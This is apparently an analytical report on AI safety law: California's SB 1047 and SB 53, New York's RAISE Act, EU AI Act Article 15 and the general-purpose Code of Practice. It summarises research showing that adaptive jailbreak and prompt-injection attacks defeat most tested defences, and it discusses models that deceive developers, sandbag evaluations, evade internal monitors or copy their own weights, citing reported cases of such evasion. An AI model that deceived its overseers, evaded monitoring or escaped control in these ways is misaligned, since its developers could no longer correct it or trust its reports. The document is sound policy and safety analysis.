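Anthropic (2024), which would have had to comply with the bill, wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July that it would support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. It mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. The bill would have let the state sue a company for large penalties because its tests did not provide reasonable assurance. Anthropic argued that this suits a mature industry with known best practices, whereas "AI safety is a nascent field" whose best practices were still a subject of original research. Anthropic was writing about safety practices as a whole, though people often cite the quote as being about testing.

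Anthropic cited its own experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic also thought it impractical to specify every test in reproducible detail before a training run that might last several months. It warned that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily require measures that didn't work.

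Anthropic proposed "deterrence" instead. Companies would have to publish a safety plan, but they would decide what was in it. Before any harm occurred, the state would mostly penalise companies that failed to publish a plan or lied about following it. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm. This approach doesn't require verifying a model in advance, but it shares negligence law's weakness of taking effect mainly after a disaster.

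Wiener accepted many of the proposals. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. The sponsor was therefore accepting part of the critics' argument about evidence. The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury and a proposed new agency, and let developers record their specific tests before release instead of before training.

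thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, a detailed commentary by a blogger who favoured the bill, reproduces the new wording. The protocol had to specify protections that would satisfy a developer's duty "to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". The claim was still about risk, and only the standard had changed. A developer that lacked convincing evidence about a model could now comply by taking sensible precautions, whereas under reasonable assurance the lack of evidence would itself have been a failure. A court would consider the quality of the company's protocol, whether the company had followed it, and how well it had investigated the risks.

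According to Calvin, the amended bill let the state's attorney general seek civil penalties only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent, but courts could still grant injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something, where a violation threatened irreparable injury. Brookings overstates the limit by applying it to all lawsuits by the attorney general. A second letter from Anthropic (2024), which its chief executive Dario Amodei sent to Newsom on 21 August, listed the power to grant such injunctions among the company's concerns. Another concern was that a state agency could set binding rules for the private auditors who would check each developer's compliance every year.

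Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this, so accounts that call his letter an endorsement overstate it. He also suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established, as they are in aerospace. Two years later, auditors still have no settled method for finding hidden objectives.

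### The veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), reprints much of his veto message. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied the same strict standards to a large model whether people used it for basic functions or critical decisions.

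Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence about what AI can do and where it is heading. He did not argue that developers would be unable to show what SB 1047 required, so it is a poor example of a bill that failed because nobody could verify alignment. Doubts about evidence had, however, already led Wiener to soften the bill.

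After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report, published in June 2025, focused less on what developers must prove and more on what they must disclose. It compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had known that smoking causes cancer and concealed it. AI companies likewise know most about their own products, and the group reasoned that publishing this knowledge would help policymakers act on evidence.

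Several parts of SB 53 follow the report closely. The group recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. SB 53 requires developers to report and lets any member of the public do so. The group wanted legislators to be able to revise the thresholds that define a frontier model, so the law has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes every year. The group also warned that sufficiently capable systems may develop deceptive behaviours and circumvent oversight, and it therefore recommended that oversight cover a company's internal use of its models. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risk that models used internally will circumvent oversight.

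Its advice on outside checks had less effect. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed annual independent audits of whether developers were following their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the audit requirement by September in response to opposition. Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, have since revived the idea of private auditing.

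### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. It also claims that no existing model had reached the computing threshold, but estimates by the research institute Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 3 above it in early 2025.

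A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company approaches matters such as setting capability thresholds, reducing risks, protecting model weights, using outside assessors, and managing the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. When the company releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders took part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but they too must report serious incidents.

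These duties concern evidence and conduct. According to the Assembly committee, SB 53 sets no particular standard for the disclosures and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Brookings' summary overstates the law in saying that the frameworks must include independent assessments. The law requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties, and that approach could be very limited. The law also does not require a company to establish that a model has no hidden objective, as Seth and Sankarapu suggest. A company does not violate the law by honestly writing that it doesn't know how to detect one.

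Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but there is an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company reported that its tests had found no sign of scheming, and the model later turned out to have been scheming, the exception would probably protect the company as long as its tests had been reasonable and it had not overstated their results.

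SB 53 deals directly with models that escape control or deceive their developers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes disasters that result from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. One kind of incident occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around that developer's controls or monitoring. This definition covers behaviour, so the developer must report the deception without having to work out whether it came from a hidden objective or some narrower fault in the model's training.

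Legislators narrowed these rules considerably before they passed the law.

| Subject | July 2025 text, with the committee's amendments | September 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Deception of the developer | Reportable unless it happens in a test designed to elicit it | Reportable only if it also demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
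| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published by the company | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |

GPT-6 Astra's evasion of internal monitors in OpenAI's own tests would mostly fall under the exception for tests designed to elicit deception. That exception is reasonable, since companies might otherwise test less, but the other limits are harder to defend. A model that escaped its developer's control and caused $900 million of damage, but injured nobody, would not trigger the rule on loss of control. Even the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would count only if it met the conditions for deception.

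A larger problem is that a developer can report only what it discovers. If a model deceives its developer successfully, the 15-day reporting period never begins. Regulators could learn a good deal from reports of failed or clumsy deception, but a lack of reports would not show that no models are deceptive.

SB 53 has civil penalties, although Seth and Sankarapu write that legislators dropped them. During negotiations, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which the attorney general can seek under the signed law. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the model's cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the cheapest model it covered, those limits were $10 million and $30 million, but the final text allowed these penalties only after harm or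 an imminent threat. SB 53's smaller penalties can apply even if nobody has been harmed.

SB 53 closely resembles the first two parts of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal. Companies choose the content of their safety plans, and the state makes them publish those plans and tell the truth about them. The 15-day deadline also matches what Anthropic had requested in place of SB 1047's 72 hours. SB 53 omits the third part, liability for a catastrophe that a poor safety plan helped to cause, so injured people must rely on ordinary negligence law. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53, although its August 2024 letter had warned that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak practices and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 also penalizes companies for breaking their own promises, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

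### The first year, and New York's version

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its most visible results are documents the companies write themselves. A developer may include its transparency report in a system card, a safety report like the one OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. That card contains far more than the law requires, including Apollo's doubts about its own test results. Another company could lawfully publish a much shorter summary and redact details to protect trade secrets or security.

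Outsiders will find it much harder to judge the incident reports, which California exempts from its public records law, along with whistleblowers' reports and the summaries of internal risk assessments. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to send the legislature and governor its first report on the incidents until 2027, and that report will be anonymized and aggregated. It may show how many incidents companies reported, but probably not which models were involved.

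New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Enforcing that ban would have required someone to judge how dangerous a particular model was, with the same shortage of evidence as under SB 1047. Legislators amended the ban before it took effect, and the revised act, which applies from 1 January 2027, is much closer to California's disclosure law.

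## The EU AI Act's robustness and cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems

California's legislators moved from regulating what a model might do to what its developer discloses, but the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, still regulates the product. Under Article 15, systems it classes as high-risk must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. The article requires these systems to resist people who try to make them misbehave. It isn't a rule about alignment, because it doesn't mention a system's goals, but this resistance is as hard to prove as the absence of a hidden objective, and for the same reason.

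### Which systems and which attacks

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes two ways for a system to count as high-risk. The system can be a product that EU law already regulates, or a safety component of such a product, with examples including medical devices, machines and toys. Alternatively, it can pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in a listed area, such as education, employment or law enforcement.

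Whether a system is high-risk depends on the use its provider intends. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it runs on a frontier model, but a tool for screening job applications built on the same model is high-risk, and the company that builds it must comply. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. Several AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose count as one system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55.

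*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, treats accidents and attacks separately. Systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" and "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The article also lists attacks and weaknesses that providers must take measures against "where appropriate".

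| Term in Article 15 | Meaning | Possible effect on a tool that screens job applications |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone manipulates the training data | The tool learns to favour one university |
| Model poisoning | Someone tampers with a pre-trained component | The tool has a hidden trigger that its provider doesn't know about |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Someone designs an input to cause a mistake | An unqualified applicant gets the top score |
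| Confidentiality attacks | Someone extracts information about the model or its training data | Earlier applicants' details leak |
| Model flaws | The Act doesn't define the term | Unclear |

Nolte and colleagues find no established counterpart to "model flaws" in machine learning research. They argue that the term should mean flaws that let an attacker exploit weaknesses specific to AI. On that reading, Article 15 would cover a hidden objective that an outsider had planted by poisoning the training data, but probably not one that arose in ordinary training and no attacker could exploit. A lawyer might call the latter a "fault" within the system, and then the provider would have to make the system as resilient to it as possible.

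The Act also uses "robustness" differently from researchers. It uses the word for resilience to unintended problems and treats deliberate interference as a cybersecurity matter. Researchers use "adversarial robustness" for a model's ability to behave correctly on inputs designed to make it fail, which the Act mostly covers under cybersecurity. Even specialists mix the terms. For example, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness under Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or third parties try to bypass its safeguards. But Article 15 mentions only "unauthorised third parties", which may not include a paying customer who persuades a system to ignore its safety rules.

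The Act gives no number for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 8 requires providers to consider the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Recital 74, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces, applies the same two considerations specifically to those three properties. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks but allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable.

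### How legislators changed the wording

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines that included resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety" and didn't mention cybersecurity. A Commission white paper took much the same approach in 2020. Nolte and colleagues trace the split between robustness and cybersecurity to the Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021. The accompanying impact assessment acknowledged that companies would have to make sure their products worked anyway, but justified the rules as a way to make "substandard operators" improve their procedures.

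*The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes the draft rule on accidents, under which high-risk systems "shall be resilient as regards errors, faults or inconsistencies". Legislators changed this to "as resilient as possible" and added a duty to take technical and organisational measures. A system that failed despite the best possible design would have broken the draft rule but not the final one. Legislators also tightened the rule on feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. The draft required providers to address biased outputs with suitable measures, while the final text requires them to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk.

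Legislators added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks to the list of attacks. The 2021 draft required measures to prevent and control attacks, and the final version also requires measures to detect, respond to and resolve them. Another new paragraph tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which implies that legislators thought the existing ones were inadequate.

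The Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the duty on attacks is slightly weaker, because providers have more control over their own faults than over other people's attacks. The opposite reading is at least as natural, since only the duty on faults makes allowance for what nobody can do. However, the article goes on to soften the duty on attacks by requiring solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

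The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published guidance on the cybersecurity duty in 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. The Centre advised that the duty applies to the whole system, so other components can compensate for a weak model. It also warned that techniques for securing AI models have limits, and that some AI technologies may not be ready for high-risk uses unless providers address those limits with other safeguards.

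### A decade of broken defences

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, could make a neural network misclassify it. Such inputs became known as adversarial examples. Researchers proposed many defences over the following years, and others kept breaking them.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in 2017. A year later, they and Anish Athalye studied nine defences from a leading conference. Seven worked by obscuring the information that standard attack algorithms use, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and the other partly. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke another 13 defences. Generating strong new attacks throughout training and teaching the model to resist them has held up better, but it gives meaningful protection only against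 the kinds of attack used in training.

Most of the broken defences had done well in their inventors' own tests, but those tests usually used existing attacks, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in defences for language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads.

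| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that reinforce the model's task or rules | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that look for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
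| Secret checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. For example, the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive search raised it to 96%. Nasr and colleagues think language model defences are tested less well than image defences were a decade ago. Simple algorithms can efficiently find the pixel changes that fool an image classifier, but automated attacks on text are slower and less reliable. A developer who tests only with a weak automated attack can easily mistake the attack's failure for evidence of a strong defence.

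People are still better than algorithms at getting past these defences. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected subset. The human result means that at least one person got past each defence, not that every attempt succeeded.

The study is a limited guide to everyday risk. The researchers gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. A job applicant who gets one attempt and no feedback is in a much weaker position. The success rates also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Filters still stop unsophisticated attackers, although stacking several of them did not stop the adaptive attacks. But Nasr and colleagues are right that no test can prove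 a defence robust, because passing shows only that the attacks tried in that test failed.

### What a certificate guarantees for an image

For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that no attack below a certain size will change the answer. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave a firm mathematical basis in 2019. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

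Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. If $p$ is above one half, the answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the image by less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With noise of 0.5 and a bound of 0.99, the certified radius $R$ is about 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

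The proof works because the noise blurs the difference between the original image and the altered one. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, the two sets of noisy copies overlap heavily, so the probability of the original answer can fall no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$. In the example, a move of 1 could reduce the probability from 99% to about 63%, still a majority. A move of 1.16 could reduce it to 50%, and another answer could then tie with it.

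Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. If 688 noisy copies all get the same answer, $p$ is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values in an image. A typical image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If each runs from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 1.16 could change every value by about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps in ordinary digital colour. Turning a single black pixel white would be a change of 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. Most rotations of the image would also be outside it, as would a sticker placed on the object in the image.

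The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct, and adding noise makes mistakes more common. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images.

There is no ready equivalent for the meaning of a prompt. A small enough change to an image's pixels leaves its content alone, but adding two words turns "approve this application" into "do not approve this application", while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Researchers can certify some text classifiers against limited edits, such as a fixed number of substituted words, but the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study could write new passages. A language model also produces open-ended text, so proving that its answer stayed the same would first require defining which answers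 count as the same.

A provider of software that reads medical scans could use a certificate as part of its evidence under Article 15, but a provider of software that uses a language model to read CVs has to rely mainly on attack tests.

### Late standards and later deadlines

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver by 30 April 2025. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A provider can use another method, but it must then demonstrate compliance itself. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) found that, despite monthly progress on the standards, it was still unclear how detailed they would be, and that the Act's provisions on robustness remained insufficiently specified.

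Work on the standards is well behind schedule. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft on quality management failed its vote in January after drawing 1,288 comments. The draft on cybersecurity reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment, on 7 May 2026, but the project's catalogue entry, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), gives a target of August 2025. Comments in Germany closed on 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN.

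It is unclear which standard now covers robustness, because the committee has apparently reorganised its series on trustworthy AI. In February, ETUC described a draft of the second part, on accuracy and robustness, as nearly ready to go to the Commission. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry still gives that part the same title and expects a German draft in January 2027, but its abstract describes a document about transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page calls the second part "Transparency", and DIN lists a new fourth part, on accuracy alone, begun on 4 August 2026.

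The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), follows Article 15 closely. It has clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each attack the article lists. Other clauses cover adversarial testing, red-teaming, assumptions about what an attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation", which suits images, and defines prompt injection separately.

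The drafters turning Article 15 into engineering requirements in 2026 have accepted the main lesson of the research on broken defences, and do not expect providers to defeat every attack. The standard's introduction says it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks" and that nobody can fully eliminate cybersecurity risks specific to AI. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a provider can use alternative measures and justify them in its technical documentation.

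Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes a standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, that covers generative AI and has 13 principles running from secure design to the end of a system's life. Following it doesn't create the legal presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission addressed its request for standards under the Act only to CEN and CENELEC. Under recital 77, providers covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, may demonstrate compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting that law's essential requirements.

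Legislators responded to the delays by postponing the duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, and negotiators reached a deal in May 2026. The resulting law entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems in the listed areas, such as employment, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply instead of 2 August 2026. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, which is 12 months after the original date of August 2027 given by Digital Policy Alert. Mondaq incorrectly gives the original date for these products as August 2026.

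No provider has yet had to comply with Article 15, and no court has interpreted it. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish their work and providers time to prepare, but until the new dates, people who apply for jobs or loans through these systems will not have the protection the Act was meant to provide.

### Does "appropriate" make the duty workable?

Read strictly, Article 15 requires something nobody can deliver. A system "shall be resilient" against attacks, with no exception for sophisticated ones. If adaptive attackers can defeat all 12 defences in a study, a provider that relies on a language model can hardly promise resilience. The system must also perform "consistently" throughout its life, even as attackers improve.

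But this reading leaves out too much of the Act. Nolte and colleagues read "appropriate to the relevant circumstances" as acknowledging that complex models cannot resist every attack, because attackers adapt and nobody can foresee everything they will try. Article 9 allows an acceptable level of remaining risk, which would make no sense if Article 15 allowed none. A court that treated "resilient" as "immune" would also effectively ban machine learning from uses that legislators chose to regulate rather than prohibit. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* develops the more moderate reading by proposing tests for appropriate mitigation, with stricter controls for more serious risks.

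A provider could install every known defence and still be unable to sell its system lawfully, because the remaining risk has to be acceptable. In that case, the provider can change the system around the model. For example, a screening tool that automatically rejects applicants can do much more damage when someone fools it than one that only suggests the order in which a recruiter should read applications. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, takes this approach further with a system that plans its actions from the user's request alone, so instructions hidden in a document cannot add new steps to the plan.

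This is the main reason Article 15 is easier to comply with than a requirement for verified alignment would be. A provider can limit what a fooled model can do without knowing how the model would respond to every input. That works best when a system has a narrow purpose, as many of the Act's high-risk systems do.

The moderate reading still depends on honest measurement. Suppose 50 of 10,000 applicants try to manipulate a screening tool. If 1% of attacks succeed, as in some tests with fixed attacks, the provider can expect fewer than one success. If 95% succeed, as they did when adaptive attackers targeted some of the same defences, it should expect about 48. Real applicants would probably fall between the two, but a provider that reported only the 1% rate would make a poor defence look appropriate.

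Researchers have known since at least 2018 that fixed tests mislead, so a provider can't easily claim that such tests are state of the art. The standard's final rules on attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria will largely determine whether providers must use better tests. Strict rules are especially important because the Act lets providers of most systems in the listed areas assess their own compliance before selling them. Authorities can inspect the documents later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but by then an attacker may have found a weakness.

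## The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 55. Customers decide what to use these models for, so a developer can't make one safer by narrowing what it does as easily as the developer of a recruitment tool can. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

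### Systemic risk and Article 55

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if training it took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

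Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", roughly what engineers call red-teaming. Developers must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

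The article doesn't mention a model's goals, but Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", so misalignment is one source of risk that developers should assess. Assessing it is a much lighter duty than proving it absent. The phrase "standardised protocols" is more of a problem, because there is no agreed standard test for hidden objectives yet.

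Where there are no harmonised standards, developers can rely on a code of practice. Under *Article 55(2)*, a developer that follows neither a standard nor a code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who drafted that chapter, divide it into ten commitments in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* and state that following them is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

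### From finding a risk to accepting it

Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking among the possible causes. A developer must assess this risk even if its model seems well behaved. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

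The developer then analyses each risk, partly by testing the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Propensities are tendencies in how a model behaves, and the Code's list of them starts with "misalignment with human intent". Affordances include the tools and computing power a model can use. Because of the "and/or", a developer could argue that testing capabilities is enough. That argument would be weak for loss of control, since the Code names misalignment as a cause of that risk. However, no provision requires a developer to establish what goals its model has.

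Samwald and colleagues define deception to include a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. Developers must use state-of-the-art techniques to "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations". The Code suggests fine-tuning as one method, which worked in the sandbagging study by AISI and others. But because the duty is only to minimise the risk, a developer can meet it and still be deceived.

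To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer sets measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". It may add propensities to the definition but doesn't have to. It must leave a safety margin in case, for example, tests fail to bring out the model's full abilities or the model subverts safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has reduced it, and must restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. However, the developer both writes and applies the criteria.

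A developer might define its lower tier for loss of control as models that cannot copy themselves to an outside server, and the next tier as models that can. For a model in the lower tier, capability tests can provide most of the evidence that the risk is acceptable. Once a model reaches the higher tier, the developer has to argue that its safeguards would hold or that the model wouldn't try to escape. Developers would have faced the same difficulty under SB 1047's reasonable assurance test.

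The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Developers can choose from examples such as filtering training data, monitoring outputs and releasing a model to a few vetted users first. They must also protect the weights from thieves and disloyal employees. The Code also treats the model as a possible insider threat, so developers must use sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights elsewhere.

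### Outside evaluators and the "similarly safe" route

Developers must normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well. The evaluators should get adequate access, which may include activations and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. A developer that searches early but can't appoint a qualified evaluator can proceed without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

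A developer can also skip outside evaluation for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model in detail and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

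This saves work on small or slightly modified models, but it gives little protection against a hidden objective. Two models with the same scores can have different goals, and a developer can't report a difference it doesn't know about. An older reference model may never have gone through the full assessment. Like the benchmark comparison in the first version of SB 1047, this route is of little use for a developer's most capable new model.

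### The Model Report

Before release, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" and the conditions under which the justification would fail. This is close to a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release, and a developer acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days late.

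| Subject | What the developer must provide | What the Code accepts when methods are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | A specification of the principles the model should follow, and its system prompt | A description of the model's actual tendencies, without proof that it follows the specification |
| Misalignment | An analysis of it as a possible source of loss of control | State-of-the-art tests and an estimate as simple as "moderate" |
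| Deception during tests | Techniques to minimise it | A safety margin for what the tests may have missed |
| Readable reasoning | Information about changes that affect safeguards, such as a less legible chain of thought | Disclosure |
| Outside evaluation | The evaluators' available reports and the reasons for choosing them | An explanation of why there were none |

Samwald and colleagues define "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology that "goes beyond best practice", and best practice as whatever developers accept among themselves. This definition partly addresses the worry that companies could agree on weak tests and call them the state of the art, but it doesn't help when the best research is also inadequate. A developer that cannot rule out a hidden objective may still release its model if it can justify the remaining risk under its own criteria. In this respect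 the Code is closer to the Machinery Directive than to the Kalkar decision.

### Four drafts and a partial set of signatures

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the safety chapter. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the group, with six vice-chairs. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they describe the Code as a voluntary tool and the outcome of nine months' work.

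The first draft, from November 2024, treated large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research as systemic risks in their own right, alongside loss of control. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, describes its changes mainly as simplification and clarification, but it also moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers only had to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected. The final text partly reverses this by making developers look for risks to fundamental rights, though discrimination is still not one of the four risks that everyone must assess. It lists the automation of AI research as a capability that might create a systemic risk.

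During the drafting, companies complained that the Code went further than the Act, especially on outside evaluation, while safety researchers wanted such evaluation to be compulsory. The final version requires it, except for similarly safe models and for developers that search for an outside evaluator without finding one. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a supportive commentary in AI Frontiers, predicted that the Code would push developers towards "measurably safer practices". That description is fair because the Code provides much better ways to measure developers' practices than models' goals.

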